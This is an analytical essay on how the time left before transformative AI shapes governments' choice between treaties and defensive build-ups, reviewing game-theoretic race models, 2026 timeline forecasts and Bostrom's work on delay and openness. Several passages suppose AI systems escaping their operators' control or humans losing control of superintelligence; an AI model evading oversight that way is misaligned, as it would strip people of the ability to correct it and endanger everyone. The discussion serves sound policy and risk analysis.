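# How lead time shapes whether governments negotiate over advanced AI or build defences against it

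## Lead time and the choices open to governments

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the economic and military balance between states. A government that expects it but does not know when it will come can prepare in two main ways. It can seek an international agreement that slows or limits development, or it can build up its own defences. Most governments would want some of both, but money, technical experts and ministers' attention are scarce, so they have to decide how much of each. Both options depend on lead time, the time left before transformative AI arrives. If that is three years, a treaty that takes six years to negotiate would come too late, and a ten-year programme to replace insecure software would be less than a third complete when the AI arrived.

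Two related but narrower terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as AI far more capable than that. Either would very likely be transformative. But a system could upset the balance between states without being general, for example if it could break into any computer network a rival depends on.

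### Four intervals

Writers on AI rivalry often run together four lengths of time, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. In January 2027 two states, a leader and a follower, both expect the first transformative AI in January 2031. The lead time is 48 months, and it is the same for both. The follower's best system performs about as well as the leader's best did in July 2026, so the gap between them is six months. (The real gap between Chinese and American models was about four months in August 2026, on one index cited in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

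Suppose the leader stops all development in January 2027. At its old pace, the follower would catch up in July. But some of that pace came from diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's published, copied or stolen work. Because the leader is no longer producing new work, the follower may need until October. Catching up would then take nine months, 50% longer than the six-month gap.

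A breakout is a secret or sudden resumption of work after an agreement to stop, and the response window is the time the follower then has to detect the advance and answer it. Suppose both states agree to stop in January 2030, when a year's work remains, and the leader secretly resumes in January 2032. The leader will gain a decisive advantage in January 2033, so the follower's response window is twelve months. If its intelligence service notices the breakout in July 2032, the follower has only six months left to respond, even though the agreement delayed transformative AI by two years.

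### What a government can do

Governments negotiate to set limits that they and their rivals all accept. This requires verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. The main losses for a state that slows its own AI development are a weaker position against rivals and delayed benefits. These losses may be smaller where research is open, meaning that developers publish their methods, code, model weights or safety findings for anyone to use.

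A government can build protective defences, such as secure software, without anyone else's consent. These defences also work against criminals and AI systems that escape their operators' control, threats that a treaty between two governments may not cover. But defenders need warning, and they get some from the adaptation buffer, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability.

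A government can also deter or coerce a rival by threatening retaliation, sanctions or sabotage against its AI programme. Coercion and protection together make up a defensive build-up, but they carry very different risks. Patching a power grid threatens no one, whereas a threat to disable a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could start a war.

Racing ahead means trying to reach transformative AI before a rival does, in order to gain a first-mover advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues object that at most one side can win the race, and it may be the rival; that racing makes war more likely; and that people could lose control of the resulting AI no matter who builds it.

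Finally, a state can accept a rival's success. Most countries have few other options. Great powers resist doing so, but they have done it, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from becoming a nuclear power in 1949.

Negotiation and protective defence compete for specialists as well as money, because the people who could design inspections of data centres are often the ones who could secure them. They also conflict over secrecy, since inspectors want to see details of a state's systems that its defenders want to hide. A state that holds back during talks falls behind if the talks fail, so a government that thinks it has eighteen months may prefer to go straight to defences it can finish in that time.

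Yet agreement and defence also support each other. A state with sound defences loses less when the other side cheats, so it can accept weaker verification in an agreement. An agreement that slows development gives defenders more time. The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their missile forces by treaty in 1972 while each kept a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for AI, with Washington pursuing safety both on its own and with others.

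A government's best choice depends on what its rival does, and three ideas from game theory describe that dependence. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 1, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0, the only equilibrium is for both to race, and each gets 1. If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, the game becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. Each side will then hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

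### How the question arose

The early literature grew out of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors so quickly that people have no time to deliberate. Some writers wanted regulation to slow the field down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, citing the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed this dispute by asking where the nuclear comparison fails.

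Two years later Shulman and Armstrong gave a fuller answer in an extended abstract. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the four-year American monopoly did not decide the arms race. An intelligence explosion might be different, because if progress became fast enough, a rival only months behind could be many generations behind in weapons technology. An accident during development could also harm every country, while only one would get the benefits of arriving first. Shulman and Armstrong therefore concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons. They also thought AI would be harder to control, because research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, with no rare radioactive material for inspectors to trace, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to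 punish.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued that governments that consider advanced AI decades ahead are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic and arm, because they can see that there is time for talks to work before they fall far behind. Waiting would put them at little disadvantage in any case, he added, since most AI research then appeared to take place in public. He was responding to a friend's warning that talk of an AI arms race might start one by making governments take the prospect seriously sooner. The worry had some basis, since the philosopher David Chalmers had reported that cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, doubted that their government would ever block advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Tomasik nevertheless thought the risk of speaking openly was small, partly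 because early discussion would give governments more time to cooperate.

This is a conjecture in support of what Tomasik called a "gut feeling", and it has no model behind it. It depends on both a long lead time and open research, and a state could have one without the other. The same essay also gives reasons for pessimism, including a 1986 finding by the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement was in force.

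Shulman and Armstrong had already identified an obstacle to early cooperation. AI brings large benefits now, and they expected that giving some of them up to avert a "distant, novel, and unpredictable advance" would be very hard politically. An outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of high risk in the near term. A government with decades to prepare therefore has time to negotiate but little pressure to do so, and much of that time may have gone before the pressure comes. Whether early awareness leads to cooperation depends on whether the extra time or the lack of pressure has the stronger effect, and neither text settles that.

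Tomasik also expected governments to take over AI development at some point, or at least to work closely with the leading company. In late 2026 private companies still build the most capable systems. A state that wants to slow AI development at home therefore has to restrain firms that may not want to slow down, which makes its promises to a rival harder to keep.

### Current forecasts of the lead time

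Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of advanced AI range from the following year to the middle of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the group was right to move its dates earlier but moved them somewhat too far. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the average of nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates, from a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

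| Source and date of forecast | What has to exist | When | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Earlier |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Earlier |
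| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Earlier |
| Metaculus, February 2026, in 80,000 Hours | AGI, by a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Two years later on both figures |
| Experts, April–May 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI on sale that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | No earlier date to compare; expected impact of AI rose |
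| Superforecasters, same survey | The same | Median 2047 | The same, with a larger rise |

Estimates at the short end have shifted a lot, in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid progress, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Around the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. This is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By April his median was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely.

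The biggest cause of that last step was a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of appearing by November. Their simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These dates rely heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company, and the group acknowledged that it had published in a hurry.

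The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. A government considering a slowdown needs this kind of estimate of how much time it has if nobody acts. The panel's question doesn't assume this, and it also requires a product on the market at a tolerable price. A state could hold a decisive system in secret for years before anything met that requirement. But the panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this condition gives a chance of roughly 40%.

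The wording of a survey question can by itself shift experts' forecasts about AI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys are subject to strong framing effects and may include too many AI optimists. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116.

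The recent record suggests giving less weight to the later dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies overestimated it slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. But the scored predictions were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The definition of transformative AI depends on how quickly a capability turns into economic or military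 power, which is a separate question.

Because the timing is uncertain, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if 2027 passes uneventfully. For governments, this counts against both relying wholly on a treaty that will take a decade and running an emergency programme that spends everything in its first year.

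## How the time left affects the incentive to race

A government may race because it expects transformative AI in 2028 and sees no time for anything else, but it may also race if it expects the technology in 2050, to avoid losing a little ground every year until then. Whether a longer lead time reduces the competition depends on what each side gains and loses in the meantime. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, starting with a single decision and then adding time.

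### A single decision

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting an AGI that someone else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has probability x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

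Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. At the baseline pace, each country expects 6, the average of A and B. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, minus the cost c. Its gain before subtracting c is 1.6, or in general (0.5 − x)(A − B).

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One accelerates, the other does not | 6.6 and 3.4 | 5.6 and 2.4 |
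| Both accelerate | 5 and 5 | 4 and 4 |

When the cost c is 1, the gain of 1.6 exceeds it, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each. When c is 2, the cost exceeds the gain, and the game is a coordination game in which the countries may settle on either 6 each or 4 each.

With the same numbers, we can calculate how likely a rival must be to hold back before a country should do the same. Holding back always lowers the country's payoff by 1.6, and it avoids the loss c only if the rival also holds back. The country should therefore hold back when the probability that the rival will do so is greater than 1.6 divided by c. This threshold is 80% if c is 2 and 32% if c is 5. If c is 1, the threshold is above 100%, so the country should not hold back even if it is certain that the rival will.

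### Adding time

In the second version of the model, each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. In any given round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, so the expected wait is 1/(1 − p) rounds, or ten rounds if p is 0.9. While they wait, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C per round if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

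(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The bracket contains the net gain from accelerating alone, as in the single decision. The factor in front of it shrinks as the wait grows, because AGI arrives only once while the interim returns come every round. If N is the expected wait, the condition simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < (N − 1)(C − F). Using the same A, B and x as before gives four cases.

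| | Holding back pays 0.1 more per round (C − F = 0.1) | Accelerating pays 0.1 more per round (C − F = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Restraint holds if the expected wait is more than 7 rounds | Restraint never holds |
| c = 2 | Restraint always holds | Restraint holds if the expected wait is less than 5 rounds |

A longer lead time makes restraint possible in only one of these cases, where countries have an incentive to race for AGI itself but careful development brings higher returns in the meantime. Where c is 2 and acceleration brings higher returns in the meantime, a longer lead time has the opposite effect. The countries fear AGI enough to be careful if it is close, but over many rounds the small extra returns from speed outweigh the danger. Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but this follows from their inequality only if C is larger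 than F.

They leave open whether F or C is larger. Acceleration in the model means moving resources from safety to speed, so F will probably exceed C unless customers or regulators punish the less careful developer or accidents set it back. This is a reason to doubt that time alone will help.

If a round lasts a year, the forecasts in the previous section fall on different sides of these thresholds. A government that believes the AI Futures Project's dates expects to wait well under five years, while one that believes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects to wait more than twenty. With c at 2 and a small premium on speed, only the first government could hold back. The payoffs are invented, so this example shows only how the model works, not what either government would do.

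### Detection and punishment

Countries that fix their pace in advance cannot react to each other. Abraham and colleagues therefore also consider a "grim trigger", under which both hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A cheat now enjoys the gain of 1.6 only if AGI arrives in the one round before its rival responds, and the chance of that is 1/N. But it brings the cost c on itself whenever AGI arrives, because by then both countries are accelerating. If D is the interim return to each country when both accelerate, their condition for restraint can be written as

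c + (N − 1)(C − D) > (0.5 − x)(A − B)/N + (1 − 1/N)(F − D).

This makes restraint possible in the case where it had looked impossible. If c is 1, accelerating alone yields 0.1 more per round, and D equals C, restraint now holds whenever the expected wait is longer than about 1.7 rounds. Where c is 2 and speed yields more, the longest wait at which restraint holds rises from 5 rounds to about 39 if D is 0.05 above C. A limit remains because both countries gain slightly more by racing together while they wait, and after enough rounds those gains outweigh c.

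These results require a country to notice its rival's acceleration within one round. If detection instead takes k rounds, and interim returns are the same at either pace, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival can respond is 1 − pᵏ, and restraint holds if 1.6 times that chance is less than c. When c is 1, detection can take up to nine rounds if the expected wait is ten rounds, four if it is five, and two if it is three. A long lead time does help in this case, because inspection can be slower.

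Lead time runs out, but in the RAND model p never changes, so after ten rounds without AGI the expected wait is as long as it was at the start. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p may fall as knowledge accumulates. An agreement that works with slow inspection at first would then need faster inspection as AGI came nearer. A known arrival date would make restraint even harder to sustain. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, neither player has a reason to hold back in the last one. Since both will defect then anyway, neither can deter defection in the round before by threatening to punish it, and the same reasoning rules out restraint in every earlier round.

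Because p is fixed, AGI arrives no sooner when both countries race, although acceleration still changes who gets it first and how dangerous it is. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to slow down, which is to gain time for safety research and defences.

### How the length of the race affects regulation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied the time-scale with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. In their main example, 100 virtual developers race each other in pairs. Each step of a race yields a benefit of 4, which the two developers share according to their speed, and the first to finish the last step wins 10,000. Safe developers give up 1 per step to take precautions. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move 1.5 times as fast, but they risk a disaster that wipes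 out their winnings, and they earn nothing in any step where they are caught. A third type, the conditional developer, starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

The incentive to race depends on how the prize, divided by the number of steps, compares with the ordinary benefit of a step, which is 4. In a race of 100 steps, which Han and colleagues call the early regime, the prize is worth 100 per step. In a race of a million steps, which they call the late regime, it is worth only 0.01 per step. When the risk of disaster is 0.6, unsafe developers take over the population in the early regime, while safe and conditional ones take over in the late regime.

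In the early regime, developers' payoffs come almost entirely from the prize. If all developers are unsafe, they collect it s times as fast, where s is 1.5, but keep it only if they avoid disaster. Universal safety therefore gives a higher average payoff when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. Imitation favours safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would be better off if all were safe, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, safety spreads without regulation, and below 0.33, regulation only delays benefits that are worth the risk.

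In the late regime, developers can instead be more cautious than their own earnings justify. Without any monitoring, two safe developers each earn 1 per step, which is half of the benefit of 4, minus a cost of 1 for precautions. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 if they escape disaster, so they do better on average as long as the risk is below 0.5. But under the model's payoffs, conditional developers displace unsafe ones once the risk passes about 0.25. Between about 0.25 and 0.5, developers therefore take precautions even though they would earn more on average without them, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

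That conclusion depends heavily on the measure of welfare, which is the average payoff to the developers. Even where a disaster can spread in the model, it spreads only among participants in the race. Someone who worries about harm to everybody else therefore has little reason to accept the advice for the late regime. The early-regime result is easier to accept, because adding outsiders' losses would only strengthen the case for regulation in the range where it already helps.

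In both Han's model and RAND's, the final prize matters less and the returns along the way matter more as the race gets longer. In Han's late regime, those returns favour caution at moderate risk, because a disaster destroys accumulated earnings and conditional developers respond to unsafe behaviour by behaving unsafely themselves. This resembles the RAND case where C is larger than F. How long a race must be to count as late depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were 100,000, a race would need ten times as many steps, so a lead time of decades could still belong to the early regime if governments expected AI to settle the balance of power permanently.

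A government may not know which regime it is in, or how high the risk is. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, suggests dealing with this uncertainty by letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and punishing only those who sign and then break it. In simulations, this produced good outcomes without over-regulation.

Experiments on such races have begun. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and language models played a race in which unsafe development advanced 1.5 units per round and safe development 1. The experiment has little bearing on lead time because it varied the risk of disaster across three levels but kept the expected length of the race at nine rounds.

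### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the public argument for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently, so the temptation to break out of a treaty would be too strong for any treaty to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts his premises but draws the opposite conclusion. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

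Three dangers follow from these assumptions. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres before the project succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its maker's survival if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions. On this reasoning, a state that values its survival should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

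Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, another name for this kind of coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. They infer that verification can work even if it is far from perfect. But the RAND game with c at 2 is also a trust dilemma, and there a state needs 80% confidence that its rival will hold back, so showing that the race is a trust dilemma does not settle how good verification has to be.

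Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States puts the risk of losing control at 10%, but thinks that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. They answer that an agreement could reduce the 20%. That is true, but the case for restraint then depends on what each government believes about the other.

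The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* examines how high the risk must be before restraint becomes stable. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. If neither side gains or loses anything when nobody builds, racing alone stops being attractive once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + L), where W is the value of winning and L the loss from doom. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Ash's figure is about right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that this might be the case, at least for an individual leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing.

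These writers disagree partly because they mean different things by restraint. For Katzke and Futerman, and in the essay, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so no rival can get it first. In the RAND model, it means that both countries continue at the baseline pace, and one of them still gets AGI first. This is why the gap between A and B strongly affects RAND's result, while the fear of losing has no effect on the threshold in the essay. A lasting ban would resemble the trust dilemma, but a slowdown that both sides expect to end in AGI is closer to the RAND game and can be a prisoner's dilemma even when both sides take the risk seriously.

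Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He argues that RAND's result applies before a race begins, and that once it is under way, even the prospect of an enormous shared catastrophe will not stop it. Each player expects to suffer the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys AGI, so the harm cancels out of the decision. The same effect appears in RAND's numbers. Against a rival that is already accelerating, a country gains 1.6 by accelerating too, whether c is 2 or 200. Tan is describing the bad equilibrium of the coordination game, which he reaches by assuming that the rival is accelerating and that the winner takes everything. If he is right, lead time matters mostly because it allows talks before the race starts.

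A race may be reversible even after it has begun. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can slow down or speed up at any moment, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable. In one of their examples with intermediate risk, a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down as well, both are better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down.

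In that example, a loss of only about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing. Faster progress on safety widens the range in which restraint is stable. On this model, lead time does more good if governments and companies use it for safety research.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead of the other, which RAND's model does not. The frontrunner and the laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where second place is just as good, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The more technological uncertainty there is in the model, the less a head start or racing determines who wins.

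Let v be the winner's advantage, u the uncertainty, and P a state's chance of winning when both follow the same policy. If the other side pauses, a state should pause too when the cost of losing control is at least

(v/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/u)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If the other side races, the threshold is

(0.85v/0.15) × (e^(0.15/u) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two equally capable states, P is one half, and the formulas give the following ranges for the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe victory.

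| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In a fourth, Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses while the laggard races. With a capability lead of 0.2 on their scale, a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, this happens if the cost is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner can pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners on safety.

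This model has no rounds, so lead time can affect the outcome only by changing the model's inputs. Uncertainty about superintelligence is probably greater while it is far off, which would make an early pause easier to sustain. Governments' estimates of the danger may also rise over time. Roussel and colleagues think this is already happening, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because President Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office and his administration later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

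### Two players, shared beliefs and a single prize

Most of these models have two players, and adding more makes restraint harder. In Han and colleagues' early regime, having more developers widens the range of risks where unsafe behaviour spreads against the common interest, and the range where safety spreads by itself disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race. More rivals also make trust harder. If a state needs 80% confidence that none of its three rivals will race, and they decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to hold back. Companies inside each country add further players.

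Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose one government puts c at 2 and the other puts it at 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, and if the first knows this, it will accelerate too. Restraint therefore depends on the less worried government. More time may help the two reach a common view of the danger, though learning more about each other's progress can intensify a race.

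Greater awareness of AI can raise governments' estimates of both the prize and the danger. If A − B and c both double, the trust a country needs stays the same. The strongest part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see what they could win. This weakens Tomasik's hope that early attention would favour cooperation, because attention helps only if it raises the estimated danger faster than the estimated prize.

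The choice between fast and slow may be too narrow. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage as a third option, and mutual sabotage becomes the equilibrium of the one-round game.

The race depends most on the assumption of a single prize, which may well be wrong. Arbel and Tokson deny that the contest with China is a race, and Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. Abraham and colleagues concede that a second mover might benefit from the leader's work, and note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. In their game with c at 1, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once second place is worth more than 5, with first place worth 10. A country that could soon copy or buy the winner's AI might well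 value second place that highly, and would then have much less to fear from slowing down.

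## Open research and the cost of slowing down

A state that slows its AI development risks losing ground to rivals and delaying the technology's benefits, and the size of each loss depends on who else slows down. If the United States alone pauses for a year, a Chinese laboratory might deliver the cures that AI makes possible with only a slight delay. If China pauses too, neither country gains on the other, but the cures arrive a full year late.

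Tomasik expected slowing down to cause only a small loss of position because most AI research took place in public. But open research can leave a leader with no time to be careful. The outcome depends on what developers publish and on how much research the rival does for itself.

### The benefits that a delay postpones

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that long delays are harmful because about 170,000 people die every day. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, and x is the probability that it kills everyone, building it adds expected years of life when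 (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

Waiting can make the launch safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, 2.5%, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, about 0.07%. The risk of catastrophe starts at p, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The delay that gives the most expected years of life is

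t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives the following delays in years.

| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | None | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | None | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Delays of around a decade are best only where the initial risk is at least 50% and safety research is slow. If safety research is fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom also finds that the best delay gets longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

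In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between its creation and its general use. He expects safety research to speed up during that pause, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A state that follows this advice postpones few benefits, but it risks losing much more of its position because it pauses when its rivals may also be close to AGI.

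The chief objection, made by the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the calculation counts only people alive now and leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. He adds that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the choice of moral framework determines the answer before the calculation begins.

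Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a moral view and did not endorse it as the whole. He also said that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Even if that describes governments fairly, it does not answer the objection, because anyone who cares whether humanity continues will count extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. The arithmetic has odd results even for existing people. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

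Even on Bostrom's terms, a short pause does little harm by postponing benefits. About 1.2% of people die over six months, so if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a six-month pause is worth having if it lowers that risk to about 8.9% or less. A government considering a pause of months is therefore likely to worry more about losing its position than about postponing benefits.

### What a leader gives away by publishing

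How much of its lead a front-runner loses by slowing down depends partly on what its rivals can learn from it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines several kinds of openness separately because they affect competition differently.

Publishing source code and scientific results spreads existing techniques quickly, and Bostrom expected the near-term effects to be good on balance. The danger comes later because, if all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them will be close to the front at the end of the race. Bostrom does not assess open data separately, but publishing data would remove one of those two differences.

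Bostrom gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is finished. If a competitor is only three months behind, a leader that does this work may lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe system performs worse than an unsafe one. He imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly, which a developer could use without being overtaken only if it were far ahead.

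A developer can also announce what its systems can do without explaining how they work. Bostrom thinks this gives governments and the public time to prepare and may help a government see when to take control of a project, but could also make rivals race harder. He is more positive about openness about goals and plans, because rivals that expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners.

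Bostrom most clearly supports openness about safety techniques, provided that it does not reveal too much else. Sharing these techniques reduces the time a careful developer loses to safety work. If published research cut that work from the six months in his example to two, a developer with a three-month lead could finish it and still be ahead. Outside researchers may also notice dangers that a developer's own staff overlook, because people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

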